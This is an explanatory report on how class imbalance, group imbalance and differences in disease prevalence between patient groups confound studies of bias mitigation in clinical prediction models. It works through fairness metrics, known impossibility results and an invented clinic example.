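# Class imbalance and prevalence differences as confounds in evaluating bias mitigation on clinical data

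## Bias-mitigation studies and the three kinds of imbalance

A clinical prediction model takes patient data, such as age, blood tests, X-rays or past admissions, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a disease or suffer an event such as death in hospital. Researchers usually fit these models by standard training, which minimizes the average error over all patients without regard to which group each patient belongs to. The resulting model often makes more errors, or different kinds of errors, for some groups than for others. Bias mitigation techniques try to narrow these differences. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, gathered 341 publications on the subject up to July 2022, most of them from 2018 or later.

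A mitigation study typically measures the performance gap, the difference in model performance between groups, before and after applying a technique, and reports the reduction as its gain. How much this gain matters depends on what caused the gap. One possible cause is initial bias, meaning systematic faults in the data or the model, such as diagnoses that doctors miss more often in one group. The gap may also be arithmetic, because if one group has more disease than another, some performance measures will differ between them even when the model recognises the disease equally well in both. Studies often describe the initial bias only by counting how many patients have the disease, how many belong to each group, and how often the disease occurs in each group. These counts aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations, and they are themselves part of the second one.

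### A typical study

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) uses US records of adults taking medication for opioid addiction as outpatients, covering 366,825 treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019. The researchers tried to predict whether a patient would drop out from 25 facts recorded at admission. They fitted four kinds of model on 70% of the records, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated the process ten times with different random seeds. The best was a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

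Among patients who had not dropped out, the gradient-boosted model wrongly flagged 57% of the Black patients and 30% of the White patients, a gap of 27 percentage points. Three mitigation techniques, applied one at a time, reduced the gap to about 3, 4 and 1 points.

*The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) follows the same pattern of training a model, measuring a gap between groups, applying a mitigation technique and measuring the gap again. It uses four kinds of model on three datasets, two clinical and one about criminal reoffending, and reports a sharp fall in the gap between racial groups after mitigation.

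### The measures

Most clinical uses apply a cut-off to the score, and the model flags patients who score above it. The measures below all compare flags or scores with what the patients turned out to have.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Other names for it are true positive rate and recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags.
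- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the disease.

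Sensitivity and the false positive rate define the operating point. Lowering the cut-off raises both, or at least lowers neither, because the model flags more patients both with and without the condition. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it measures how well the model ranks patients but gives no information about the operating point.

A model can have high AUROC and accuracy and still miss most positive cases. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) tested a widely used model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.86 and its accuracy was about 90%, but at the cut-off of 0.5 its sensitivity was only about 26%, so it missed about three of every four patients who died. Because only 11.6% of the test patients died, a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been right 88% of the time. *Beyond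 Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer records from the same Boston hospital. When the training data were reweighted to mitigate bias, AUROC and accuracy stayed high and false positive rates dropped close to zero in every group. But median sensitivity across ethnic groups fell to between roughly 0.15 and 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the unmitigated model and the other techniques.

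Positive predictive value differs from sensitivity and the false positive rate in that prevalence, the share of patients with the disease, enters its formula directly:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

So two groups with the same operating point and different prevalence must have different positive predictive values, except in degenerate cases. Groups with different operating points and different prevalence can also have the same positive predictive value, and the opioid study seems to be an example. Wang and colleagues' rates for the gradient-boosted model imply a sensitivity of roughly 79% for Black patients and 56% for White patients. In their data, 60% of Black patients' episodes ended in dropout, compared with 53% for White patients. Putting these into the formula gives a positive predictive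 value of about 68% in both groups. A clinician who followed up the flags would find them right equally often for Black and White patients, despite a 27-point gap in the false positive rate.

Three fairness criteria recur in this literature. In the notation used here, A is the patient's group, Y = 1 means the patient has the disease, and Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the patient.

- Demographic parity asks for equal shares of flagged patients: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
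- Equal opportunity asks for equal sensitivity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).
- Equalised odds asks for equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates, so the same equation has to hold for Y = 0 as well.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the last two in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was a poor criterion. For example, if 10% of one group and 2% of another have a disease, a perfect model flags 10% and 2%, which violates demographic parity. A model can also satisfy demographic parity by flagging the right patients in one group and arbitrary ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. Some clinical researchers therefore record the share of each group that is flagged without trying to equalise the shares. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression*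 does this and also compares calibration and positive predictive value by race.

Equalised odds implies equal opportunity, so equal opportunity is the weaker criterion. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) call it the stronger of the two in the text of their review, *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, although the definitions in their table are correct. Studies often summarise equalised odds as one number, the equalised-odds difference, which is the larger of the sensitivity gap and the false-positive-rate gap.

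### The techniques

Researchers sort mitigation techniques by when they intervene. Hort and colleagues counted 123 publications that change the training data, 212 that change the training process, and 56 that change the outputs of a finished model. Of these publications, 70 combine approaches.

Techniques that act on the data (pre-processing) add, remove, relabel or reweight patients before training. Resampling drops patients from a large group, or duplicates or synthesises patients for a small one. Reweighing, the version that Wang and colleagues used, keeps every patient and multiplies each one's influence on the training by a weight:

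weight(a, y) = Pr(A = a) × Pr(Y = y) / Pr(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the frequency that the combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual frequency in the data.

In-processing techniques change training by putting the fairness criterion into the objective, either as a penalty for unequal error rates or as a constraint on them. Wang and colleagues used exponentiated gradient reduction. This method trains a model, checks which constraints it violates, shifts weight towards the patients involved, and trains again, ending with a random mixture of the models it has trained. It needs a model type that can handle this reweighting, so they did not run it on their neural network.

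Post-processing techniques adjust a model's outputs by giving each group its own cut-off, and leave the model itself unchanged. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose cut-offs that achieve equalised odds with the fewest errors, sometimes by picking at random between two cut-offs.

A single study can use all three approaches. *Trustworthy AI for radar vital signs* describes synthetic radar recordings for the under-represented sex, an equalised-odds penalty during training and separate cut-offs for men and women. The proportions in healthcare look roughly like those in the wider field. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, found 21 studies (60%) with a strategy in the design of the algorithm and 10 (29%) that changed the data. The design category is broad, though, and includes studies that merely included or excluded race or sex as a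 model input.

### Three imbalances in one invented clinic

Suppose a clinic has records of 10,000 patients. Group A has 8,000, of whom 800 (10%) have the disease. Group B has 2,000, of whom 40 (2%) have it. These data are imbalanced in three ways: group A is larger than group B, most patients don't have the disease, and the disease is more common in group A.

Class imbalance means that far fewer patients in the whole dataset have the condition than lack it, or the reverse. In the clinic, 840 patients (8.4%) have the disease and 9,160 (91.6%) do not. Group imbalance means that the groups being compared have unequal numbers of patients, here 8,000 and 2,000. A prevalence difference means that the share of patients labelled as having the condition differs between groups, here 10% and 2%, a gap of eight percentage points. These labels may be wrong, and may be wrong more often in one group, because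 they come from patient records.

Each of the three can change while the other two stay put:

| Version of the clinic | Group A, diseased / all | Group B, diseased / all | Diseased overall | Share in group A | Prevalence difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 800 / 8,000 | 40 / 2,000 | 8.4% | 80% | 8 points |
| Class imbalance removed | 4,128 / 8,000 | 872 / 2,000 | 50% | 80% | 8 points |
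| Group imbalance removed | 620 / 5,000 | 220 / 5,000 | 8.4% | 50% | 8 points |
| Prevalence difference removed | 672 / 8,000 | 168 / 2,000 | 8.4% | 80% | 0 points |

In the algebra behind the table, w is the share of patients in group A, p is the share of all patients who have the disease, and d is the prevalence in A minus the prevalence in B. A's prevalence is then p + (1 − w)d and B's is p − wd. Any choice of w, p and d gives a possible clinic if both prevalences are between 0 and 1. This condition limits d when the disease is rare. In the clinic described, A's prevalence can't exceed B's by more than 10.5 percentage points, because at that difference no one in B has the disease.

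Removing one imbalance can leave another unchanged and make a third worse. If the clinic's researchers balance the groups by discarding 6,000 group A patients at random, about 200 of the 2,000 patients left in A are diseased, compared with 40 of the 2,000 in B. The groups are now the same size, but the prevalence difference is still eight points and class imbalance is slightly worse, with 6% diseased overall. Al Noman and colleagues did this with real records. They cut every combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance down to the size of the smallest, deliberately ignoring who had died, and retrained the last part of their model on the result. They state that equal representation doesn't imply equal prevalence or equal error rates.

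Reweighing removes the prevalence difference between groups from the training data and changes nothing else. For the clinic, the formula gives each of group B's 40 diseased patients a weight of 4.2 and each of group A's 800 a weight of 0.84, while healthy patients' weights stay close to 1. The weighted data match the bottom row of the table, with 8.4% diseased in both groups and group B still making up a fifth of the total. If the two groups had equal prevalence, every weight would be 1, however small group B was. Wang and colleagues describe reweighing as raising the weight of groups with limited data, and recommend it for disparities that arise from "imbalanced representation in data". Their description fits a method for correcting group imbalance, but reweighing leaves the groups' relative sizes unchanged.

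Real datasets usually have all three at once. In the intensive-care records that Röösli and colleagues studied, 13.2% of stays ended in death. White patients accounted for 71% of stays and had a death rate of 12.9%, while Black patients accounted for under 10% and had a death rate of 9.2%. The records are nearly even by gender. Women accounted for 45% of stays, and the death rates were 13.5% for women and 13.0% for men. The same dataset can therefore have a large prevalence difference for one comparison and almost none for another.

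*Change is Hard* (2023) uses a closely related scheme for general machine learning. It separates class imbalance from attribute imbalance (here called group imbalance), and defines attribute imbalance assuming even labels, to keep the two effects separate. Its third category is a spurious correlation between label and attribute that holds in the training data but not in the test data. A prevalence difference is also a correlation between label and group, but it isn't necessarily spurious in that sense, because it may hold just as strongly among the patients on whom the clinic will use the model.

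### A naming trap

Most of machine learning uses "class imbalance" for labels, as Röösli and colleagues do, but some tools for checking data use it for groups. Amazon Web Services' *Class Imbalance (CI)*, a documentation page for its bias-checking tool SageMaker Clarify, defines the measure as (nₐ − n_d) / (nₐ + n_d), where nₐ and n_d are the numbers of patients in the two groups. The formula doesn't use labels, so the invented clinic's value of 0.6 would be the same if half the patients had the disease. The value would be 0 for the version with two groups of 5,000, even though only 8.4% of those patients have the disease. Amazon Web Services' *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists the prevalence difference separately as "Difference in Proportions of Labels", which is 0.08 for the clinic.

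The tool is now closed to new customers, but its terms have spread to health research. Rodrigues and Recamonde-Mendoza, in *Bias Propagation in Health AI*, report a "Class Imbalance" of −0.122 for sex and 0.952 for age in a diabetes survey. Neither figure reflects how many people have diabetes, which they report separately as 35,097 with and 194,377 without.

Their experiment on that survey also shows why the name matters. They deliberately distorted the training data, partly by removing 85% of the women without diabetes and 85% of the men with it. Accuracy for women fell from 86% to 53%. "Class Imbalance" for sex moved from −0.122 to 0.247, meaning women went from about 56% of the training data to 38%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which for a yes-or-no label equals the size of the prevalence difference, rose from 0.024 to 0.681. A prevalence difference of 68 percentage points, which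 makes sex alone almost enough to predict the label, is a much more plausible cause of the lost accuracy than a modest shortage of women. Someone who checked only "Class Imbalance", in either sense of the phrase, would miss the prevalence difference.

### Two inferences that a confound can spoil

A confound is a factor that varies with the suspected cause and also affects the result, which makes it hard to tell which of them was responsible. Mitigation studies rest on two inferences, and the imbalances above can confound both.

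A performance gap between groups is sometimes read as evidence of a biased model. Wang and colleagues, for example, take the higher false positive rates of Black and older patients to suggest that their models rely on "spurious patterns or proxies". They may be right, and they have other evidence. An analysis of which inputs drove the predictions showed that race raised the predicted risk of dropping out for Black patients and lowered it for White patients. Leaving race out of the inputs cut the gap for the gradient-boosted model from 27 points to 16 and hardly changed its overall AUROC. But a model that had learned only that 60% of Black patients and 53% of White patients drop out would also shift predictions in those directions and show a smaller gap without race. Ranking performance was similar in the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.67 for Black patients and 0.69 for White patients. Whether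 a seven-point difference in prevalence is enough to produce a 27-point gap depends on how the scores are spread around the cut-off.

Hardt and colleagues call a test oblivious if it uses only the group, the true outcome and the prediction or score, as all the measures above do. They proved that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain causal set-ups that people would judge differently for fairness. The size of a gap therefore isn't enough to determine its cause, even with unlimited patients. Hort and colleagues treat fairness as the absence of bias and use "bias mitigation" and "fairness improvement" as synonyms. This is harmless in a survey of methods, but in a clinical study it assumes that a gap reflects bias before anyone has looked at the data.

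One partial remedy is to compare groups in which the outcome is about equally common. In Röösli and colleagues' test data, 8.5% of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, died in hospital, against 8.3% of privately insured patients. The model was still distinctly worse at ranking Medicaid patients by risk, which a prevalence difference can't explain. Their comparison of Black and White patients is harder to interpret. They argue that the higher death rate among White patients (11.3% against 9.7%) should have put the model at a disadvantage, which makes its better results for White patients more telling. But a higher death rate helps on one of their two measures, the area under the precision-recall curve, because its chance level is the death rate, as they note. Their other measure, AUROC, doesn't have this problem.

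The other inference is that a technique that narrowed the gap must have corrected some fault. This inference is confounded by whatever else the technique changed. Separate cut-offs are the simplest example. They leave every patient's score unchanged, so the model distinguishes patients who drop out exactly as well as before, yet for the gradient-boosted model they produced the largest reported reduction in the gap of the three techniques, from 27 points to about 1. Wang and colleagues also observe that in some of their comparisons the gap narrowed while the false positive rate got worse for both groups, which is hard to describe as correcting a fault.

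Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, and concluded that two errors had confounded earlier comparisons of bias-mitigation techniques. Researchers had compared techniques built on different underlying models, so an apparent fairness gain could come from a more accurate model. They had also compared techniques that equalise error rates only approximately with separate cut-offs for each group that equalise them exactly, which lowers accuracy more. To compare the techniques fairly, Cruz and Hardt undid the fairness constraint on each model by choosing new cut-offs for accuracy alone. They then found that adjusting the most accurate model's cut-offs by group matched or beat every other technique they tried, at every level of remaining disparity. Their data were tables of survey answers, not hospital records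 or images, so the ranking of techniques may not carry over to clinical data. The two errors can occur in any study that changes the model and the fairness technique at the same time.

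## When a difference in prevalence produces a performance gap

The invented clinic has 8,000 patients in group A, of whom 10% have the disease, and 2,000 in group B, of whom 2% have it. Suppose its researchers have a model that turns a patient's test results into a score. In both groups, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for diseased patients. The model therefore separates diseased from healthy patients equally well in A and B.

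The AUROC is also the same in both groups. A random diseased patient's score minus a random healthy patient's score is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

### One cut-off on the score

If the clinic flags everyone who scores above 1, sensitivity is 84% and the false positive rate is 16% in both groups, so the equalised-odds difference is zero. Sensitivity depends only on the scores of diseased patients and the false positive rate only on the scores of healthy ones, so changing the ratio of diseased to healthy patients can't affect either.

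Positive predictive value depends on patients both with and without the disease, and it differs greatly between the groups. The model flags about 1,815 patients in group A, of whom 673 (37%) have the disease, and about 345 in group B, of whom 34 (10%) have it. The model also violates demographic parity because it flags 23% of patients in group A and 17% in group B.

Accuracy usually changes with prevalence because it equals prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate). Here it is 84% in both groups only because the cut-off lies halfway between the two means, which makes the model equally good at classifying diseased and healthy patients. With a cut-off of 1.5, accuracy would be 90.9% in A and 92.8% in B.

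All these figures assume unlimited patients. With real samples, class imbalance and group imbalance add noise, mostly to sensitivity, because group B has only 40 diseased patients. Chance alone would produce a sensitivity gap of about five percentage points on average between A and B, even though the model's true sensitivity is the same in both groups. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) analyses six fairness measures independently of any particular dataset and finds that equal opportunity and equal positive predictive value are more sensitive to class imbalance than equal accuracy.

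### One cut-off on the risk

A clinic might prefer to set its cut-off on risk, for example by following up everyone whose chance of having the disease is at least 10%. It then has to convert scores into risks. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after seeing a score s are the odds before seeing it multiplied by how much likelier that score is among diseased patients than among healthy ones. For these two normal distributions the multiplier is exp(−(s − 2)²/2) / exp(−s²/2), which simplifies to exp(2s − 2). Taking logarithms gives

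log-odds of risk = 2s − 2 + logit(prevalence), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The last term is −2.20 for group A and −3.89 for group B. A score of 1 is neutral evidence because 2s − 2 is then zero, so a patient's risk equals their group's prevalence, which is 10% in A and 2% in B. A patient in group A therefore reaches the 10% risk cut-off at a score of 1, but a patient in group B needs a score of 1.85.

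A model that knows each patient's group, or can infer it, will make this adjustment if it is well fitted. The operating points then separate:

| Measure | A, either cut-off | B, score cut-off of 1 | B, risk cut-off of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 84% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 16% | 3% |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 10% | 26% |
| Share flagged | 23% | 17% | 4% |
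| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 96% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The sensitivity gap is now 28 points. In group B the model finds 22 of the 40 diseased patients, compared with 34 at the score cut-off, and its false positives fall from 311 to 63. The model's risks are still correct for every patient, given their score and group, and it ranks patients equally well in both groups. A study that reported only the sensitivities would probably describe the gap as underdiagnosis of group B. Accuracy is higher in group B than in group A, even though the model misses nearly half of group B's cases.

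The size of the gap depends heavily on how well the model separates diseased from healthy patients. If their mean scores are d standard deviations apart, the two groups' score cut-offs differ by 1.69/d standard deviations. For a weaker model with d = 1 (AUROC 0.76), the 10% risk cut-off gives a sensitivity of 69% in A and 12% in B. For a nearly perfect model with d = 4 (AUROC above 0.99), the same eight-point prevalence difference gives sensitivities of 98% and 94%. A small prevalence difference can produce a large gap when the model is weak, because the patient's own data carry less information and the risk estimate depends more on prevalence.

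### Calibration against equal error rates

Two well-known results show that even a better-designed model usually can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates, though the results use different definitions and have different exceptions.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a risk score can satisfy three conditions together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal prevalence. The conditions are: calibration within each group, equal average scores for diseased patients in both groups, and equal average scores for healthy patients in both groups. A score can nearly satisfy all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal. The result covers any way of producing the scores, including human judgement.

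In the clinic, the calibrated model gives diseased patients an average risk of 47% in group A and 24% in group B. For healthy patients the averages are 5.9% and 1.6%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked with flags instead of scores. Rearranging the definition of positive predictive value (PPV) gives

false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity.

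If a model has the same PPV in two groups with different prevalence, it can't also have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both, except in degenerate cases such as a model that makes no false positives. Chouldechova used this to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its PPV was about equal for Black and White defendants at the cut-offs of interest, but 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants in the data reoffended, so its error rates had to differ.

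The equation requires some difference in error rates but doesn't determine its size. In the opioid study by Wang and colleagues, PPV was about the same for Black and White patients, so the ratio of false positive rate to sensitivity had to be a third higher for Black patients. With equal sensitivity, false positive rates of 40% for Black patients and 30% for White patients would have satisfied the equation. The actual rates were 57% and 30%, because the model also had higher sensitivity for Black patients.

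A calibrated score can in some cases give equal error rates at a given cut-off, so the two results are too broadly summarised when people combine them, as they often do, into "calibration is incompatible with equal error rates". Chouldechova's result concerns equal PPV, which calibration does not guarantee, as Chouldechova notes. The clinic's model is perfectly calibrated, but at the 10% risk cut-off its PPV is 37% in one group and 26% in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem concerns average scores, so it does not rule out equal error rates at one particular cut-off. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the exact conditions under which a calibrated score can achieve them, which depend on how informative the patient data are.

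The clinic can report calibrated risks with equal error rates in both groups, but it loses most of the information in the model's score. Suppose it flags everyone who scores above 1.1, then reports each patient's risk as the disease rate among the flagged or unflagged patients in their group. Flagged patients get a risk of 40% in A and 11% in B, and unflagged patients get 2.3% and 0.4%. These risks are calibrated, and at the 10% risk cut-off they give a sensitivity of 82% and a false positive rate of 14% in both groups. But a patient in group B with a score of 1.2 has a 3% risk, which the clinic would report as 11%.

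### What standard training does by default

These theorems describe what is possible. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that, without intervention, standard training tends towards calibration within groups and away from equal error rates.

Their results compare a model with the best possible one, which predicts the true probability of the outcome from the patient's data and group. The excess risk is how much worse the model's average loss is than the best model's. They proved an upper bound on the calibration gap, meaning the average distance between a patient's score and the actual disease rate among patients of the same group with that score:

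calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess risk / κ)

Here κ is a constant that depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared error. So a model can't be close to the best possible predictions and badly calibrated for the groups on average. The other result is a lower bound on the separation gap. This is the average distance between the mean score of patients with a given outcome in one group and the mean score of all patients with that outcome:

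separation gap ≥ (noise) × (spread in prevalence) − 2 √(excess risk / κ)

Noise is the share of the variance in outcomes that even the best model can't predict. Spread in prevalence is the average distance between a group's prevalence and the overall prevalence. As training improves, the last term shrinks and the bound rises towards the product of noise and spread. The bound imposes no constraint when noise is zero (perfect prediction) or spread is zero (equal prevalence), which matches the exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

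For the clinic, noise is 0.59 and spread is 0.026, so the bound for the best model is 0.015, which is also its actual separation gap. The separation gap is far smaller than the 28-point sensitivity gap because it averages over all patients, most of whom are healthy members of group A. A model can therefore have a small separation gap and still perform poorly on diseased patients in a small group.

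Liu and colleagues also tested this on census data for 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. With more training examples, a measure closely related to the calibration gap shrank, while the separation gap did not. Leaving group membership out of the model made the scores only slightly less calibrated.

Models tend towards calibration under three conditions: the type of model is flexible enough, there is enough training data, and the group can be approximately predicted from the inputs. Clinical datasets can easily have too little data on a small group. The upper bound for a single group has the group's share of patients in the denominator, so in the clinic it is twice as loose for B as for A. Calibration is also a weak requirement. A model that gave every patient their group's prevalence would meet it, but would be useless for telling sick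 patients from healthy ones.

### Infra-marginality

Economists encountered a version of this problem before machine learning researchers did. An outcome test looks for discrimination by comparing how often decisions are right in each group. If searches of one group's cars find drugs less often, the police may be searching that group on weaker evidence. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) explains why this inference can be wrong. Police discriminate when they require less evidence to search one group than another, but the success rate averages over everyone searched, including people for whom the evidence far exceeds the threshold for a search. If one group has more of these people, the success rates will differ even when the police apply the same threshold to both groups. Using 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, the paper found that this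 problem can distort outcome tests in practice as well as in theory.

*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) considers two possible reasons why COVID-19 tests might come back positive more often for Black patients than for White patients. Doctors may be requiring stronger signs of illness before testing Black patients. But infection rates per head were much higher among Black people, so the same pattern could arise even if doctors used one testing threshold for everyone.

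The clinic applies the same 10% risk cut-off to everyone, yet two measures suggest opposite biases. Flags are right 37% of the time in group A and 26% of the time in group B, which under an outcome test would suggest that the clinic flags group B on weaker evidence. But the false positive rate is 16% in group A and 3% in group B, which suggests that the clinic is too quick to flag group A.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extended the argument to algorithms and to nearly all the usual error measures. They argue that if a false positive does the same harm to every patient, and so does a false negative, one risk cut-off for everyone gives the best decisions, and that differences in error rates mostly reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions. In their main example, again from criminal justice, a model of violent reoffending had an AUROC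 of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, but a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants, whose recorded rate of violent rearrest was 21%, compared with 12% for White defendants. To equalise the false positive rates without changing the cut-off, they had to degrade the predictions for Black defendants until the AUROC was 0.57, barely better than chance.

The argument holds only if the scores are accurate estimates of risk and the groups' risk distributions differ. The distributions can easily differ, even when prevalence doesn't, because two groups can have the same average risk but a different spread around it. Accurate scores are much harder to achieve. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that recorded outcomes may be wrong more often in one group, in which case a model can look accurate and still misjudge that group's risk. So infra-marginality explains how a gap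 can arise without any fault in the model, but it can't establish that a particular gap arose that way.

### The same counts with the opposite pattern

Corbett-Davies and Goel also say that where prevalence differs, false positive rates generally differ too, unless prediction is perfect. This is true of the clinic's model at the risk cut-off but not at the score cut-off, where prevalence is five times as high in A as in B and the error rates are identical. Whether error rates differ depends on how the prevalence difference comes about and whether the model uses group membership.

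Imagine a second clinic with exactly the same patient counts. Here the disease depends on a family history. Among patients who have one, 21% are diseased, and among those who don't, 1% are, in both groups alike. Group A has 3,600 patients with a family history and group B has 100. This gives 800 diseased patients in A (756 + 44) and 40 in B (21 + 19), as before. A model that flags everyone with a family history performs as follows:

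| Measure | First clinic, score cut-off of 1: A / B | Second clinic: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% / 84% | 94.5% / 52.5% |
| False positive rate | 16% / 16% | 39.5% / 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 37% / 10% | 21% / 21% |
| AUROC | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.74 |

The pattern has reversed. Positive predictive value is now equal across the groups, but the error rates differ widely and even AUROC differs slightly, although neither model uses group membership. The number of patients and the number diseased in each group are not enough to predict which pattern will occur.

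Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give a general account of this. They draw causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, connecting the patient's data X, the disease label Y and the group A. In some problems the data cause the label, as smoking causes cancer. In others the label causes the data, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. They don't treat the group itself as a cause of anything. It is linked to X or Y through unobserved factors that differ between groups. This gives four simple ways in which groups can differ:

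| Type of shift | Direction | Differs between groups | Same in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Data cause disease | How common each set of patient data is | Risk for given patient data |
| Outcome shift | Data cause disease | Risk for given patient data | How common each set of patient data is |
| Label shift | Disease causes data | Prevalence | How the disease shows up in the data |
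| Presentation shift | Disease causes data | How the disease shows up in the data | Prevalence |

The first clinic shows label shift, and the second shows covariate shift. Presentation shift is what this report calls a presentation difference. Outcome shift usually changes prevalence as well, because the same patient data then correspond to different risks. Real problems may combine several of these shifts, and Pfohl and colleagues also give graphs for the combinations.

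They then examined what each graph implies about the best possible model. Equal error rates at every cut-off are guaranteed only under label shift with a model that doesn't use the group. Under label shift, diseased patients' data have the same distribution in both groups, and so do healthy patients' data. A score computed from those data alone must therefore also have the same distribution in both groups, both among diseased patients and among healthy patients. Every cut-off then gives the two groups the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, however poor the model is.

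The argument for equal error rates fails if the model takes group as an input, because two patients with otherwise identical data can then get different scores. Under covariate shift, it fails even without group as an input, because diseased patients' data already differ between the groups. In the second clinic, most diseased patients in group A have a family history, but only about half of those in group B do. Under presentation shift, error rates can differ even when prevalence is equal. In all three cases, equal error rates are no longer guaranteed, though they might still occur by chance.

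The results for calibration are almost the reverse. If the best possible model uses group as an input, a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups under all four shifts. If it doesn't, only covariate shift guarantees this. In the first clinic, equal error rates therefore come with miscalibration within each group. A model fitted to all 10,000 patients without this input would use the overall prevalence of 8.4%, and at a 10% risk cut-off it would have a sensitivity of 82% and a false positive rate of 14% in both groups. But among patients given a risk of exactly 10%, the true risk would be 12% in group A and 2.4% in group B.

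Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory in simulations. For label shift, they used the clinic's separation of two standard deviations, with prevalences of 50% and 10%, and fitted gradient-boosted trees to 50,000 simulated patients. Among patients with the same true label, performance was stable across groups only under label shift, and only when the model didn't have the group as an input. Adding the group as an input generally improved predictions in both groups, except where it added no information. But it often raised sensitivity and lowered specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model doesn't flag), or the reverse. At their cut-off of 50%, the clinic's formula gives the best model without the group a sensitivity of 72% in both groups. With the group, sensitivity is 84% in the high-prevalence group and 46% in the other.

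These results show that a prevalence difference sometimes, but not always, shifts error rates, even though the formulas for sensitivity and the false positive rate don't contain prevalence. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) come close to assuming that it never does. They call sensitivity and AUROC "prevalence-independent" and infer from large gaps in both that prevalence alone can't explain the differences between their patient subgroups. Their conclusion may well be right, but the inference is weak for sensitivity because they formed the subgroups partly from the model's own predictions, so the model almost certainly distinguishes between them.

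In practice, researchers don't know the causal graph, so they have to argue for one from medical knowledge or test its implications. Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted form of evaluation for such tests.

### When the inputs reveal the group

Many studies leave race or sex out of the inputs, which might seem to put them in the one case where equal error rates follow. Often it doesn't, because other inputs reveal the group. Pfohl and colleagues write the best prediction from a patient's data as an average of the group-specific predictions, each weighted by the probability that the patient belongs to that group given the data:

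E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] × P(A = a | X)

If the data identify the group almost perfectly, one weight is close to 1 and the others close to 0, and the model behaves as if it had the group as an input. Its scores are then calibrated within each group, and under label shift its error rates differ between groups.

Proxy strength, meaning how accurately the other inputs predict the group, therefore matters a great deal. To see how much, give the first clinic's model one more input, a guess at the patient's group that is right equally often in A and in B and has no other connection to the disease. The best model then behaves like this at a 10% risk cut-off:

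| How often the guess is right | Sensitivity: A / B | False positive rate: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 82% / 82% | 14% / 14% |
| 90% | 83% / 73% | 15% / 8% |
| 99% | 84% / 59% | 16% / 4% |
| 100% | 84% / 56% | 16% / 3% |

A 90% accurate proxy gives about a third of the full sensitivity gap, and a 99% accurate one gives nearly all of it. The gap grows slowly at first as accuracy improves because group A is much larger than group B. At 90% accuracy, almost a third of the patients labeled B are really from A, which keeps the estimated prevalence for B well above 2%.

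In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) also found that many chest X-ray models ranked patients equally well across race groups but had different operating points for each group. They didn't test whether prevalence was the cause.

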